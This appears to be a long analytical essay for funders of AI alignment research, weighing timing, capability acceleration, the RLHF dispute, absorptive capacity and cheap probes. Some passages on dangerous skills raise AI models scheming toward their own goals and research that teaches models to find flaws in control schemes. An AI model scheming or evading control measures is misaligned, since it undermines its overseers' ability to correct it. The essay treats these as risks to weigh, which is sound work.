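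The comparison optimistically assumes that people would get the answer right today. If their answer also had only a 70 percent chance of being right, starting now would yield $3 million, and AI would need to be right only 40 percent of the time to match that (ignoring the harm from wrong answers). Conceptual work is also the most prone to nearsightedness, because people may spend years defining a property that the eventual systems don't have. Someone who thinks human progress on these questions has been poor can therefore reasonably prefer to wait.

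On balance, it still makes sense to pay for some of this work now. It costs a few salaries rather than a large computing budget, so there is less to save by waiting. It also determines what automated researchers will later work on. If thousands of agents are about to optimise a measure of honesty, a better definition of honesty is more useful before they start than after. This is Ord's argument for steering early. Some of the work may also have to be done in sequence, so that adding people would not speed it up. Nate Soares has proposed a simple model of this kind of research.

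### What would reopen the decision

A premature direction is ready to pursue when the reason for waiting has gone. If the right kind of AI didn't exist, the sign is that researchers can produce the failure they want to study in a real model instead of imagining it. If the field had no measure of progress, the sign is a test that different groups accept and that a bad method would fail. If the work needed too much expert labour, the sign is that AI can do the most labour-intensive part, as seems to have happened with some formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software.

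Company-wide figures are a poor guide to the last of these. OpenAI's success rates mix tasks as different as watching a training run and writing code, and staff may hand over different tasks from month to month. A better method is to set aside ten tasks from the research direction and give them to each major new model. Epoch did something like this with basic charts. Once Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, Epoch dropped the task from its tests and began using AI for it.

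The funder should write the conditions down when declining, because it is easy to explain away a change later. The calculation provides some of them. A funder who gives early need a 20 percent chance, and still expects the price to be $1 million in two years, should start as soon as the present price falls below $2.8 million, since both choices then yield $7.2 million. A record for the example might say that the direction is worth funding but premature, and that the funder will reconsider if:

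- a competent team offers to do the work for less than $2.8 million;
- the chance that the need arrives within two years rises above one third;
- a new model completes at least seven of the ten tasks to the standard expected of a colleague;
- somebody demonstrates the failure in a model that people actually use;
- or twelve months have passed.

Someone has to be responsible for checking these conditions, and the funder should share the conditions with the applicants, who will probably be the first to notice when one is met. It also helps to record the reasoning behind each number. If the 20 percent came from one forecaster who later changes it, the funder can quickly redo the calculation.

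The date matters even if nothing else happens, because a funder can always find a reason to wait for the next model. If each two-year wait carries a 20 percent chance that the result will be needed before the wait ends, a funder who waits three times has a 49 percent chance of being too late. The funder should also expect a new saving from each delay. Once the price has fallen to $1 million, waiting another two years can save at most that much. If the result is worth $10 million, waiting again makes sense only if the chance of needing it during those two years is below 10 percent.

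## Whether the research would make AI more dangerous

Most poor grants only waste money, but a grant that brings dangerous AI closer can do more harm than good. Funders therefore have to estimate the harm as well as the benefit.

Alignment research can make AI more dangerous in two ways. It can make AI systems better in general, or more profitable, so that companies reach dangerous systems sooner and safety researchers have less time. It can also build a specific dangerous skill that no company was pursuing, such as finding flaws in the safeguards that contain an AI system. Companies already spend so much on general abilities that a small project can hardly change when dangerous systems arrive, but it might be the main reason AI systems gain a dangerous skill that nobody else is working on.

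### Soares's model

Some researchers admit that their work advances capabilities but say that it advances alignment more. Nate Soares thinks most such work does more harm than good. In his simplified model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can split 900 of these into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 fall into four chunks that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Research that brings AGI two years closer makes alignment fail, even if it also completes the 900 person-years that can be split up, because 24 years is too short for the 25-year chunks.

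Soares expects that many researchers can easily share the work of observing current models, but that work requiring the right concepts has to be done in sequence. He doubts that a crowd could have produced general relativity faster than one researcher thinking for years. He also thinks fields tend to form around slightly wrong ideas, which persist until a new generation knows enough to see the problem and is still young enough to approach it differently. If alignment needs three such corrections, five years won't be enough. People often defend capabilities research by arguing that talented people will flock to alignment once there is a dangerous system to study. In Soares's model, those people would arrive in time to help only with the work that can be shared.

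The result depends heavily on the assumption that AGI is 26 years away. If it were 40 years away, losing two years would make no difference, and if it were 20 years away, alignment would fail anyway. A fairer test would treat AGI as equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now. The sequential work then has a 62.5 percent chance of finishing first, and each lost year lowers that by 2.5 points. If the divisible work independently has a 50 percent chance of finishing, alignment succeeds 31 percent of the time. A research programme that raised the 50 percent to 60 would be worth doing even if it brought AGI up to 4.2 years closer. One that raised it only to 51 percent would be worth doing only if it brought AGI closer by less than about six months.

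Lost time matters more when the deadline is nearer. If the sequential work takes five years and AGI arrives between 2 and 10 years from now, one limit falls to ten months and the other to five weeks. But a single project would have to be remarkably influential to bring AGI five weeks closer. The model gives a good reason to value time and to be wary of any large programme that would bring AGI much closer. It doesn't show that work which advances both alignment and capabilities is usually harmful, because that depends on how much sooner such work makes AGI arrive, which the model doesn't estimate.

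Soares makes an exception for agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed agents. He thinks this work is more sequential than most, and that if it went well enough to advance capabilities, it would probably have advanced alignment a lot too. Its researchers also rarely publish record-breaking machine learning results. But he warns that if unusual research speeds up AI at all, it is more likely to speed it up a lot, because nobody else was about to have the same idea, so funders shouldn't assume that obscure theory is harmless.

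### What a day costs

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, thinks the question should be answered with numbers. He would multiply how much a project accelerates AI development by the harm from each unit of acceleration, then subtract the result from the progress the project makes on safety.

Suppose the whole field reduces the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points a year. If dangerous AI arrives a day sooner, the field loses a day of work, which costs

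2 / 365 ≈ 0.0055 percentage points

A project that cuts the risk by 0.01 points but loses one day still has a net gain of 0.0045 points. If it loses two days, it has a net loss of about 0.001 points. It breaks even at 1.8 days.

A day of acceleration is a lot for one project. Christiano guesses that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about speeding up AI progress, they would speed it up by less than 1 percent. One percent of a year is 3.65 days. Speeding up AI by that much would subtract 0.02 points, while the field's work adds 2. The project in the example does a two-hundredth of the field's work, so its share of the acceleration would be about 26 minutes. It would have to speed up AI by 100 times that before it did more harm than good. If Christiano is roughly right, a few unusual projects cause most of the harm, and a funder should look for those instead of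 marking down every project a little.

His figure is only a rough guess, and the harm from losing a day is uncertain too. The lost days come at the end, when the field may be larger and have more realistic systems to study. If the field is then reducing risk by 6 points a year, the break-even point falls to about 0.6 days. But Christiano expects faster progress now to slow progress later, partly because companies will already have taken some of the easy gains. If that cancels half the acceleration, the funder can accept twice as many days of initial acceleration.

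Hendrycks agrees that the aim is to improve safety relative to capabilities, but he would rather researchers didn't make this trade at all. He advises them to keep their effect on general capabilities as small as possible, because competition and wishful thinking will distort their estimates. By its advocates' estimates, the one-day project is 4.5 times as good as a safer project that cuts risk by only 0.001 points without speeding up AI. But if they have overestimated the benefit by a factor of two and underestimated the acceleration by the same factor, the project really cuts risk by 0.005 points but speeds up AI by two days, and so does net harm. Hendrycks's rule is therefore sensible when the applicant supplies the numbers, though a funder with independent estimates can subtract the harm from the benefit instead.

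The two also disagree about what counts as a capability. Hendrycks means general abilities such as reasoning, planning and accuracy on standard tasks. He says work on truthfulness combines accuracy, which is a capability, with calibration and honesty, which are safety goals, so researchers can pursue calibration and honesty without pursuing accuracy. Christiano answers that false statements are a major obstacle to selling AI, so honesty would also bring in money. Hendrycks accepts that safer products may attract investment but thinks this effect is very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly.

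### The dispute over human feedback

RLHF is the usual example of safety research that sped up AI. Christiano defended his work on it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that researchers can hardly work on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solution and seen where it fails. Debate and similar methods also use RLHF's technical ingredients. He thought RLHF had contributed little to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted RLHF once they needed it.

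A critic in the comments found this hard to believe so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The critic credited RLHF with most of that success and estimated that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had impressed people mainly because it was free and easy to talk to, and that the public had not noticed how good language models already were but would have found out soon anyway.

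The best evidence in the exchange came from two OpenAI models. The company had trained text-davinci-002 on answers that people rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference, though OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. The critic later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Microsoft seemed to have trained without RLHF. It behaved so badly that the critic considered it commercially unviable. Others answered that Microsoft had just trained it poorly, since Sydney repeated itself more than earlier models that also lacked RLHF. Nobody settled whether a chatbot trained well by imitation would have been good enough to sell.

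The two sides did eventually put their estimates in units of time, which a funder can convert at 0.0055 points a day:

| Estimate | Time lost | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, for his own work on RLHF and early language models | A few days (say 3) | 0.016 |
| Christiano, for the release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| The critic, for ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | 0.3 to 0.6 |

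The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would put the harm from RLHF at 0.15 to 0.3 points or more. That is equivalent to one or two months of the whole field's work. RLHF might have been worth that harm if later alignment methods depend on it and work, but probably not otherwise. Christiano accepts that most of the benefits he claims would not be real if the whole approach were impractical. The dispute over RLHF is therefore as much about whether it helps with alignment as about how far it sped up AI.

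Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that it also matters when people do things, and that a harm has to be compared with the benefits. He is right about the logic, but an advocate who discounts the harm because companies would soon have done the work must discount the benefit for the same reason.

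RLHF might also have done harm by hiding problems. Suppose a company releases a model only if it thinks the risk is below 5 percent, and safety research cuts the risk from 8 percent to 4. The company then releases the model, so the public faces a 4 percent risk instead of none. Christiano doubts that withholding RLHF would have forced companies to find deeper solutions, because they had plenty of cruder ways to hide the same faults. The argument that hiding a fault does harm is stronger when the fault would otherwise have kept a dangerous model off the market.

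### The 2026 debate on philosophical reasoning

RLHF made AI more useful as a side effect, but some researchers now want to improve certain abilities on purpose so that AI can help with alignment. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny expect people to leave more and more decisions to AI, and think it safest to do so with systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. It would then help if AI became good at alignment research before it became much more capable in other ways. Wei Dai suggests in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* that AI with better strategic judgement might recognise that letting AI improve itself is too dangerous, and help people arrange a pause. He warns that this could backfire if the AI is not aligned.

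Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and their colleagues have started on this work by measuring conceptual reasoning, the kind of argument people use when they can't run an experiment or write a proof. They built three benchmarks with Anthropic. One has 407 handwritten questions on decision theory, including some in which a model must deal with copies of itself, according to Anthropic's alignment blog. Another tests whether a model's answers to conceptual questions are consistent. Cooper argues that once AI matches human experts, it may do far more work on reducing risk than people can, so it matters how early AI reaches that level relative to the dangerous abilities.

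A critic of these proposals argued on LessWrong that alignment research and AI development share many bottlenecks. Models do both badly because they handle messy concepts poorly and are unreliable when nobody can check the answer. Fixing these weaknesses would speed up both, leaving less time for work that AI can't hurry, such as persuading legislators to support a pause. The critic also doubted that better reasoning would be enough for people to hand alignment research over to AI, because they would still have to trust it.

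The critic's strongest objection is that advocates seem to hold three inconsistent beliefs: outsiders can easily improve these skills, the skills overlap with general capabilities, and companies have already made all the easy improvements in general capabilities. If outsiders can make easy progress on a skill that matters for AI development, then companies have missed something, and the outsiders' success would speed those companies up. An advocate can resolve the conflict by denying the overlap, but the critic doesn't think anyone can separate the skills that cleanly.

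In one reply, a researcher who had helped write the decision-theory questions compared philosophy with Ainu, a language few people speak. Somebody could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu without improving how it debates ethics in English. Outsiders can make easy progress because companies don't care about Ainu, even though most of the skill overlaps with what companies do care about. Similarly, the researcher had seen older Claude models make absurd arithmetic errors in decision theory that they didn't seem to make elsewhere. A few training examples might fix that by teaching the models to apply their existing mathematical ability to decision theory.

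This resolves the apparent contradiction, but only for skills that resemble Ainu. Moral philosophy may be one, because answers about what is good don't directly help anybody design a neural network. The critic was most worried about general skill at judging vague research ideas, which is much less like Ainu, since it could help with new architectures. The researcher answered that companies have better ways to train that skill. In mathematics or programming, a company can generate a billion attempts, pick out the one with a clever new idea and reward it. Philosophy has no comparable way to identify the good attempts, so work on it would be an inefficient way to make a model creative at AI development.

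The two sides also disagreed about how far a method spreads. The critic pointed out that a simple prompt, asking a model to "think step by step", led to the reasoning models that companies now sell. Training on logic puzzles has also improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests. The researcher granted that new techniques often spread but proposed to make datasets instead, for example by recording philosophers' discussions. Capabilities researchers had often told the researcher that such data was too far from commercial tasks to help much. A funder can therefore treat data on a narrow subject more leniently than a new training technique, but should ask for models to be tested before and after training, on programming and AI research as well as philosophy.

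The researcher also complained that the critic had listed downsides without weighing them against the benefits. Other alignment work has side effects too, so it isn't enough to point to an alternative. But the critic had claimed only that the work took unnecessary risks when research on training or on models' awareness of tests looked equally promising, not that it was harmful on balance. That argument could justify refusing a grant even if the work would do more good than harm, because the money could fund the alternatives instead.

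### Dangerous skills that nobody else is building

In the same exchange, the researcher raised a danger that may be more serious than faster progress. Research could teach AI skills that help it take power but are far from anything companies train. For example, outsiders could presumably make models much better at finding flaws in control schemes. Companies would not have developed that skill soon on their own, so the project would be responsible for nearly all the harm.

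williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, makes this objection to philosophical reasoning itself. Current models are already somewhat misaligned, williawa argues, and weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops them from scheming, or secretly working towards goals of their own. Better reasoning might turn scattered bad tendencies into a consistent plan. People would then get less useful work out of AI before it became dangerous. The essay that williawa criticises also treats scheming as a bigger concern than faster progress, but its authors expect conceptual reasoning "to accelerate AI safety more than it accelerates scheming." Both sides are making forecasts about how reasoning and goals will combine in future models, and a benchmark that measures only reasoning can't settle that.

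Suppose a dataset would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 points, but has a 5 percent chance of adding 0.1 points by making schemers more competent. The expected harm is 0.005 points, so the dataset is still worth making if that is the only harm. If it also brings dangerous AI one day closer, and this adds 0.0055 points, the total harm is 0.0105 points, slightly more than the benefit. A funder who checks each harm separately would approve the project, because neither alone exceeds the benefit.

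Two projects with the same budget can carry very different risks. A test that shows whether a model can find flaws in a control scheme may help people fix the scheme. A large training set for the same skill gives that skill to any model trained on it. An applicant who needs only the test should not also release the training set.

### How funders have handled it

The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard measures such as accuracy. The rule is easy to apply, because an applicant whose only evidence of safety is a higher accuracy score clearly fails. But as one reader pointed out, it doesn't exclude everything that advances capabilities. A tool that explains how models work might help developers more than safety researchers and still qualify.

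The Long-Term Future Fund, which EA Funds is replacing with a Transformative AI Fund, relied more on judgement. Its managers considered whether grants might advance AI capabilities or cause other harms, and raised concerns with one another. One manager doubted that any action meant to help the long-term future could have much more than a 60 or 70 percent chance of turning out well, and admitted that the fund had not tracked its harmful grants properly. One potential donor said they had withheld $300,000 to $400,000 from the fund because of this worry about harm.

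Another manager pointed out that refusing a grant can also speed up AI. Some people who wanted to work on safety were applying to capabilities teams at Anthropic because they could find no other secure job close to safety. The manager thought most past advances by people concerned with safety came from deliberate work on capabilities, and that side effects of safety research had mattered much less, with RLHF as the main exception. If so, a funder should be most suspicious of a plan to build a more capable system to study it. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that deliberate acceleration needs much stronger evidence than people usually offer. Even Christiano has some sympathy for this view, because researchers can often wait for more capable models and then do the same work.

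Funders also have options short of refusal. They can pay for a narrower version of the project, or restrict who gets the results. Cooper and Oesterheld's group did the latter with an early dataset, as *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* explains: people had to request access and use it for AI safety or related research. Suppose the two-day project could take any of three forms:

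| Version of the project | Cut in risk (points) | Days lost | Net effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full project, published openly | 0.010 | 2 | −0.001 |
| Full project, shared with selected groups | 0.007 | 0.5 | +0.004 |
| Test only, without the training method | 0.004 | 0 | +0.004 |

Both restricted versions do less for safety than the full project but are better on balance. Restricting access works only if the technique stays secret, and even a vague description can let somebody reproduce it. If the restricted-access version leaked and the full two days were lost, it would be worse than open publication, because it would still have reached fewer safety researchers. The test-only version doesn't depend on secrecy, so it is the safer choice when the two scores are this close.

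Whether to publicize research is a separate decision from whether to publish it. Christiano thinks people should object less to safety research that improves products and more to companies that use it to generate hype. He praises Anthropic for training a conversational model similar to ChatGPT early on and using it for research without drawing attention to it. A funder can similarly allow a technical paper but rule out a public demonstration.

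Outside review is most useful before the work starts, since nobody can withdraw a technique once others know it. The reviewers should include somebody who thinks the project is a bad idea and somebody who trains large models and can judge whether a company would want the result. They can usually review the plan in public, unless the idea itself is dangerous. The critic in the 2026 debate also suggests that researchers commit in advance to a policy for handling dangerous results. The funder can make this a condition of the grant and specify what would trigger the policy, such as an unexpected improvement in programming or in finding flaws in safeguards. The researchers would then have to stop and consult the reviewers before sharing anything, even though they will probably be eager to publish.

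## Whether the direction can use more money

A direction can be important, tractable and safe and still have no good use for another $10 million. Its absorptive capacity is how much new money it can turn into good work within a given time. Turning money into research requires capable researchers, supervisors, computing power, access to suitable AI models and somebody who can judge the results. If one of these is missing, paying for more of the others achieves little.

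### Finding the shortage

A funder can ask a group what it would do with twice its present budget, and what might stop it. If the group would hire six people, the funder should ask how many good applicants it had for its last vacancy. Each kind of shortage leaves different signs:

| What is short | Likely sign | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Well-paid posts stay empty | Fellowships, or recruiting from nearby fields |
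| Supervisors | The group turns away good applicants because nobody can train them | Paying senior researchers to supervise |
| Computing power | Experiments wait for weeks, or use models that are too small | A computing budget |
| Access to models | The method needs a model's internals and the developer won't share them | An agreement with the developer, or work on open models |
| Judges | Nobody can say whether last year's results were right | Paid reviewers, or a better test |

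Applicants have a reason to say they lack money, because that is the problem a funder can most easily solve. Records of how long jobs stayed unfilled and how much money was left at the end of last year are more reliable. Leftover money doesn't prove that the group is short of something else, though, because a small group may sensibly keep a reserve. The funder should also ask what would run short next. A group that gets all the computing power it wants may find that nobody has time to run the experiments.

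The obstacle to using more money is sometimes mundane. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, spent months looking for what would keep it from growing. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that it then raised investment for a supply chain that could deliver many more phones, before any surge in donations arrived.

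AI now produces mathematical results faster than people can assess them, so reviewers are becoming scarce. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, which funds basic science, have committed $15 million to an effort that will pay mathematicians to evaluate such work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). Conceptual alignment research could easily run short of reviewers too.

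### Money without people, and people without money

The square-root formula for combining funding and talent shows why a shortage matters so much. Suppose that a direction's yearly output is

√M × √T

where M is its funding in millions of dollars and T is the number of people able and willing to do the work. With $4 million and 16 people, the output is 2 × 4, or 8 units. If funding rises to $16 million and nobody joins, output rises only to 16. Four times the money has produced twice the output.

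| Funding | People | Output | Gain from another $1 million | Gain from another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 16 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| $16 million | 16 | 16 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| $1 million | 64 | 8 | 3.3 | 0.06 |

The last row describes a direction with more talented people than it can pay. Perhaps 64 people would like to do the work, but most of them have to earn a living some other way. The output is the same as in the first row, but another $1 million adds 3.5 times as much as it would there. A fellowship that trained more people for this direction would be close to useless, because there is no money to employ them.

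The formula tends to overstate how much more money would help, because it assumes that money can always partly make up for missing people. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year and nothing else is worth buying, 16 researchers use up $4 million and a fifth million adds nothing. AI agents have made the formula's assumption more realistic. The extra $12 million in the second row comes to $750,000 per person, more than enough to pay for as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher uses. Whether that would double a researcher's output depends on how much of the work an agent can do and whether the researcher has time to check it.

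The gain from a grant also depends on what the new staff would otherwise have done. Suppose a $1 million grant pays for four researchers who produce 0.6 units in the neglected direction but would otherwise have produced 0.5 units in another alignment direction. If nobody can replace them there, the field gains only 0.1 units. Hiring people from outside alignment avoids most of this loss.

### Set-up costs in an empty direction

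*A cause can be too neglected* is an essay prompted by little-known animal welfare problems, such as the treatment of fish used as bait. It argues that the first people to work in an area have to build up basic knowledge from scratch, usually in a new organisation where nobody has enough experience to mentor them. They may also have to persuade donors to care about an unfamiliar problem. The first grants therefore achieve little, as in any direction with S-shaped returns. The essay recommends considering how much further work in the area could achieve once this groundwork is done.

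Suppose that the first $3 million spent on a direction produces nothing, and each later $1 million produces 0.8 units. The best alternative yields 0.5 units per $1 million. A funder with $4 million to spend would get 0.8 units from the new direction and 2 from the alternative. The new direction is better only if the total, x million dollars, satisfies

0.8 × (x − 3) > 0.5x

which means that x must be above 8. With $20 million, the new direction yields 13.6 units and the alternative 10. So the later rate of return shows whether the direction is promising, and the size of the likely budget shows whether it is worth starting. If another funder has already paid the set-up costs, they no longer matter and even a small grant is worthwhile.

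Set-up costs are also a reason not to start too many directions at once. A funder who put $12 million into one direction like this would get 7.2 units. If the funder split the money between two such directions, they would pay the set-up costs twice and get only 4.8 units, less than the 6 from the alternative.

The costs are lower if people can bring skills from elsewhere. One reader of the essay expected animal campaigners to have most of the expertise they needed. The author replied that the campaigners' experience of lobbying legislators would carry over, but their methods for pressuring well-known companies would not, because few of the bait sellers' customers care about animals. Similarly, researchers developing a new kind of test for language models can borrow code and staff from neighbouring projects, whereas a new mathematical theory may need years of work on definitions before a second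 person can contribute.

An advocate can blame almost any disappointing result on set-up costs, so the funder should ask in advance what has to exist before useful work begins, what it will cost and how long it will take. Another reader suggested imagining that the work has succeeded and adding up what it cost, including any new PhDs it required. A first grant that produces no useful research may still be worth making if it shows how promising the direction is.

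### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

A funder who can't wait for new people to train could try to attract established scientists. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) estimated what this costs at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He measured how closely each topic matched scientists' earlier work, then used data on who applied and how much money was on offer to infer how much money would make up for a poorer match. He found that a scientist would need roughly $4 million in expected funding to change topic by 30 percent, which was a common size of change in the data. This amount is far more than the NIH awards through any of its usual grants.

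The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) found that the closeness of scientists' earlier work to a topic affected applications much more than money did. Being among the closest 1 percent of scientists had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A funder should therefore begin with the few people who already do almost the same work under another name. A modest grant may be enough for them, while even a large prize may fail to attract an eminent scientist from a distant field.

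Scientists would spend the $4 million on research, so it isn't simply a price for switching. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost. It is less clear how long the effect on scientists' choice of topic lasts. In 2019 Myers wrote that grant winners' work moved towards the topic but that the effect faded after four to five years, while his 2023 lecture slides, *The Economics of Science*, describe the changes as persistent.

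Alignment researchers, especially theorists, can probably switch topics more easily than biomedical scientists, whose laboratories, equipment and staff suit their present topic. They may still struggle in the new area. FQxI's *Risky Business* reports that scientists who move to a new field are at a disadvantage whether they are young or old, probably because they know less of its established work. A neglected direction has less of this work for newcomers to catch up on, but that also leaves them less to learn from.

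### What happened when the NIH budget doubled

Between 1998 and 2003, the US government raised the NIH's budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion, a 66 percent increase after adjusting for the rising cost of research. The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen found in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (2008) that the number of biomedical publications from US laboratories kept growing steadily but did not accelerate much.

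If the square-root formula held and the number of scientists had stayed the same, 66 percent more money would have produced 29 percent more output. But laboratories also hired many more postdocs, so one might have expected a larger increase. Publications are a crude measure, though, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the extra money. Freeman and Van Reenen think the data fit the view that slower funding growth would have produced more science, but accept that it is hard to tell.

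They are more certain about the harm that followed. By 2007 the NIH's budget was 6.6 percent lower than in 2004, after adjusting for general inflation. The NIH cut new awards by 20 percent between 2003 and 2006, while new applications rose. By 2007, scientists were submitting about two proposals for each award they won. Young researchers who had trained during the boom suffered most. Sampat (2024), in *Doubling Down*, calls the effects of the doubling "mixed, at best" and notes that yearly budgets had pressured the NIH to hand out money quickly.

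Newcomers can struggle to find jobs even if funding never falls. Suppose a direction grows from 10 people to 30 in two years by hiring 10 a year. If it then stays at 30 and a tenth of its staff leave each year, it will have only three openings a year. A fellowship that still trains 10 people a year would train more than three for every opening.

Fast growth also tends to cost more. Economists often assume that the extra cost of expanding rises with the square of the number of people added in a year, so the extra cost of adding 20 people in one year would be twice that of adding 10 a year for two years. Freeman and Van Reenen therefore recommend gradual increases, and suggest that universities keep part of each grant to support researchers when funding levels off.

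AI safety has already had a smaller boom and bust. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which depended on the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, greatly increased the money available, and some people left their jobs to start new organisations. FTX collapsed the same year. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nonprofits had been counting on grants the fund had promised.

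### The money available in 2026

Potential donations are now far larger. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*, estimates that Anthropic's staff had pledged about $23 billion of stock to charity by then, and that the company would match this with roughly $53 billion more. The company has also put shares worth about $74 billion into a charitable fund. Its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price, but they are not legally bound to.

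Much of this money isn't available yet. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and Anthropic has not said when its own fund will start paying out. Staff may also put shares into donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on to charities.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe roughly estimated that wealth from leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving, Pollard reports. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expected about $40 billion a year if both Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares, according to Stan. These figures cover every cause, and most of the money may go to global health or something else. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, lists AI resilience as one of three initial programmes, alongside work on curing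 diseases. But if 1 percent of the $37 billion went to alignment research, it would pay for almost 1,500 researchers at $250,000 each, which may be several times the number of safety researchers the AI companies employ.

The evidence for a shortage of people to evaluate grants is stronger than the evidence for a shortage of good projects. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave about $40 million in 2024 and more than $140 million in 2025, after going from one grant investigator to three. A staff member estimated that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If so, the field could have used much more money in 2024 than it received. But the funder was judging its own grants, and it is too early to know what most of the 2025 projects will achieve.

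Coefficient Giving concluded that it spent too slowly on technical safety in 2024, partly because it struggled to hire senior staff. Tyler John, who used to work there, reports that he regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough get rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to evaluate them. The organisation has also estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as its own marginal spending on AI safety, because they include work it is badly placed to fund, though any funder has some reason to praise the projects it recommends. A rejected application therefore doesn't prove that the direction can't use more money.

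New donors may find it even harder to judge proposals. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* describes a group chat where somebody asked for recommendations to pass on to Anthropic employees, and everybody put forward their own charity or project. A donor given such recommendations may fall back on well-known organisations, leaving a small direction short of money even in a year of record donations.

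The source of the money can matter too. METR told Transformer that it refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. An organisation like this may be able to use much more money and still turn down some of the richest potential donors.

### Too much for this year

A direction that can't absorb $10 million this year may still be the best place for some of it. Suppose the first $3 million would yield 0.8 units per $1 million and anything beyond that only 0.1, while the best alternative yields 0.5. The funder has three options:

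| Grant to the direction | Spent on the alternative | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | 5.0 |
| $3 million | $7 million | 5.9 |
| $10 million | Nothing | 3.1 |

Rejecting the direction loses 0.9 units, and giving it everything loses 2.8. It may still be reasonable for a large foundation to reject it, because a $3 million grant can take as much staff time as a $10 million one. But the foundation should give that reason and pass the proposal to a smaller funder instead of recording that the direction lacked merit.

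The amount of money a direction can use usually rises if somebody works on raising it. Suppose a direction has four experienced researchers, each of whom can supervise two newcomers. At $250,000 a year per person, it can use $3 million a year at first for these twelve people. After two years of supervision, the newcomers can supervise others, so the direction can use more.

| Period | Yearly budget if all newcomers stay | Yearly budget if half of them stay |
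|---|---|---|
| Years 1 and 2 | $3 million | $3 million |
| Years 3 and 4 | $9 million | $6 million |
| Years 5 and 6 | $27 million | $12 million |

In either case, the direction can use $10 million a year by year 5. Finding four more experienced researchers now would immediately raise the limit to $6 million. Supervisors are therefore especially valuable, and it makes sense to pay for their time even though their own research will slow down. A fellowship that pays newcomers but doesn't provide supervisors would not raise the limit.

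Flexible grants can help people move in from other fields. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* suggests that capacity-building grants may let researchers pursue promising new topics if the terms are loose enough. *Off the beaten path* cites evidence that a Howard Hughes Medical Institute programme encouraged biomedical scientists to explore new lines of work. Myers points out that hardly any funder pays scientists just to change their focus, because grants almost always also require them to produce research. A year's salary to learn the new subject might be cheaper than a prize large enough to make an established scientist take the risk alone.

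Shared tools make each new person productive sooner. In biology, the OpenAI Foundation is supporting more than $125 million in grants for datasets that any researcher can use. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) explains that no single institution may have enough reason to pay for such datasets. A neglected alignment direction might need a set of models with known faults, or a standard test that saves each group from building its own. Building these tools can use a fair amount of money with few people, but it still requires somebody who knows what later researchers will want.

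These remedies take time. If the results could be needed within two years, recruiting a few people from related work is better. With more time, the funder can promise several years of support and release more money as supervisors arrive. The promise should include enough money to keep people employed for a while if growth stops, since few people will leave a secure job for a direction that might lose its only funder.

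## Running a cheap probe

A funder may know who would do the work, what it would cost and what harm it could cause, but not whether the method works. The remaining option is a probe, a small, time-limited study to decide whether a direction merits more investment. (This is unrelated to the linear probes that read a model's internal activity.) A probe is only worth paying for if some result would change what the funder does next.

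### What the information is worth

Suppose that a $20 million programme has a 10 percent chance of yielding $100 million of value and otherwise yields nothing. Its expected value is $10 million, half its cost, so the funder should refuse it. A probe would cost $0.5 million. A good direction passes it 80 percent of the time, and a bad one passes by mistake 10 percent of the time. The chance of a pass is

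0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

Good directions account for 0.08 of that, so a pass raises the chance that the direction is good to 0.08/0.17, or 47 percent. The programme is then worth 47 − 20, or about $27 million. Multiplying by the 17 percent chance of a pass gives an expected value of $4.6 million, or $4.1 million after paying for the probe. If the direction fails, the chance that it is good drops to 2.4 percent and the funder refuses the programme, as before.

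The false-positive rate matters a great deal:

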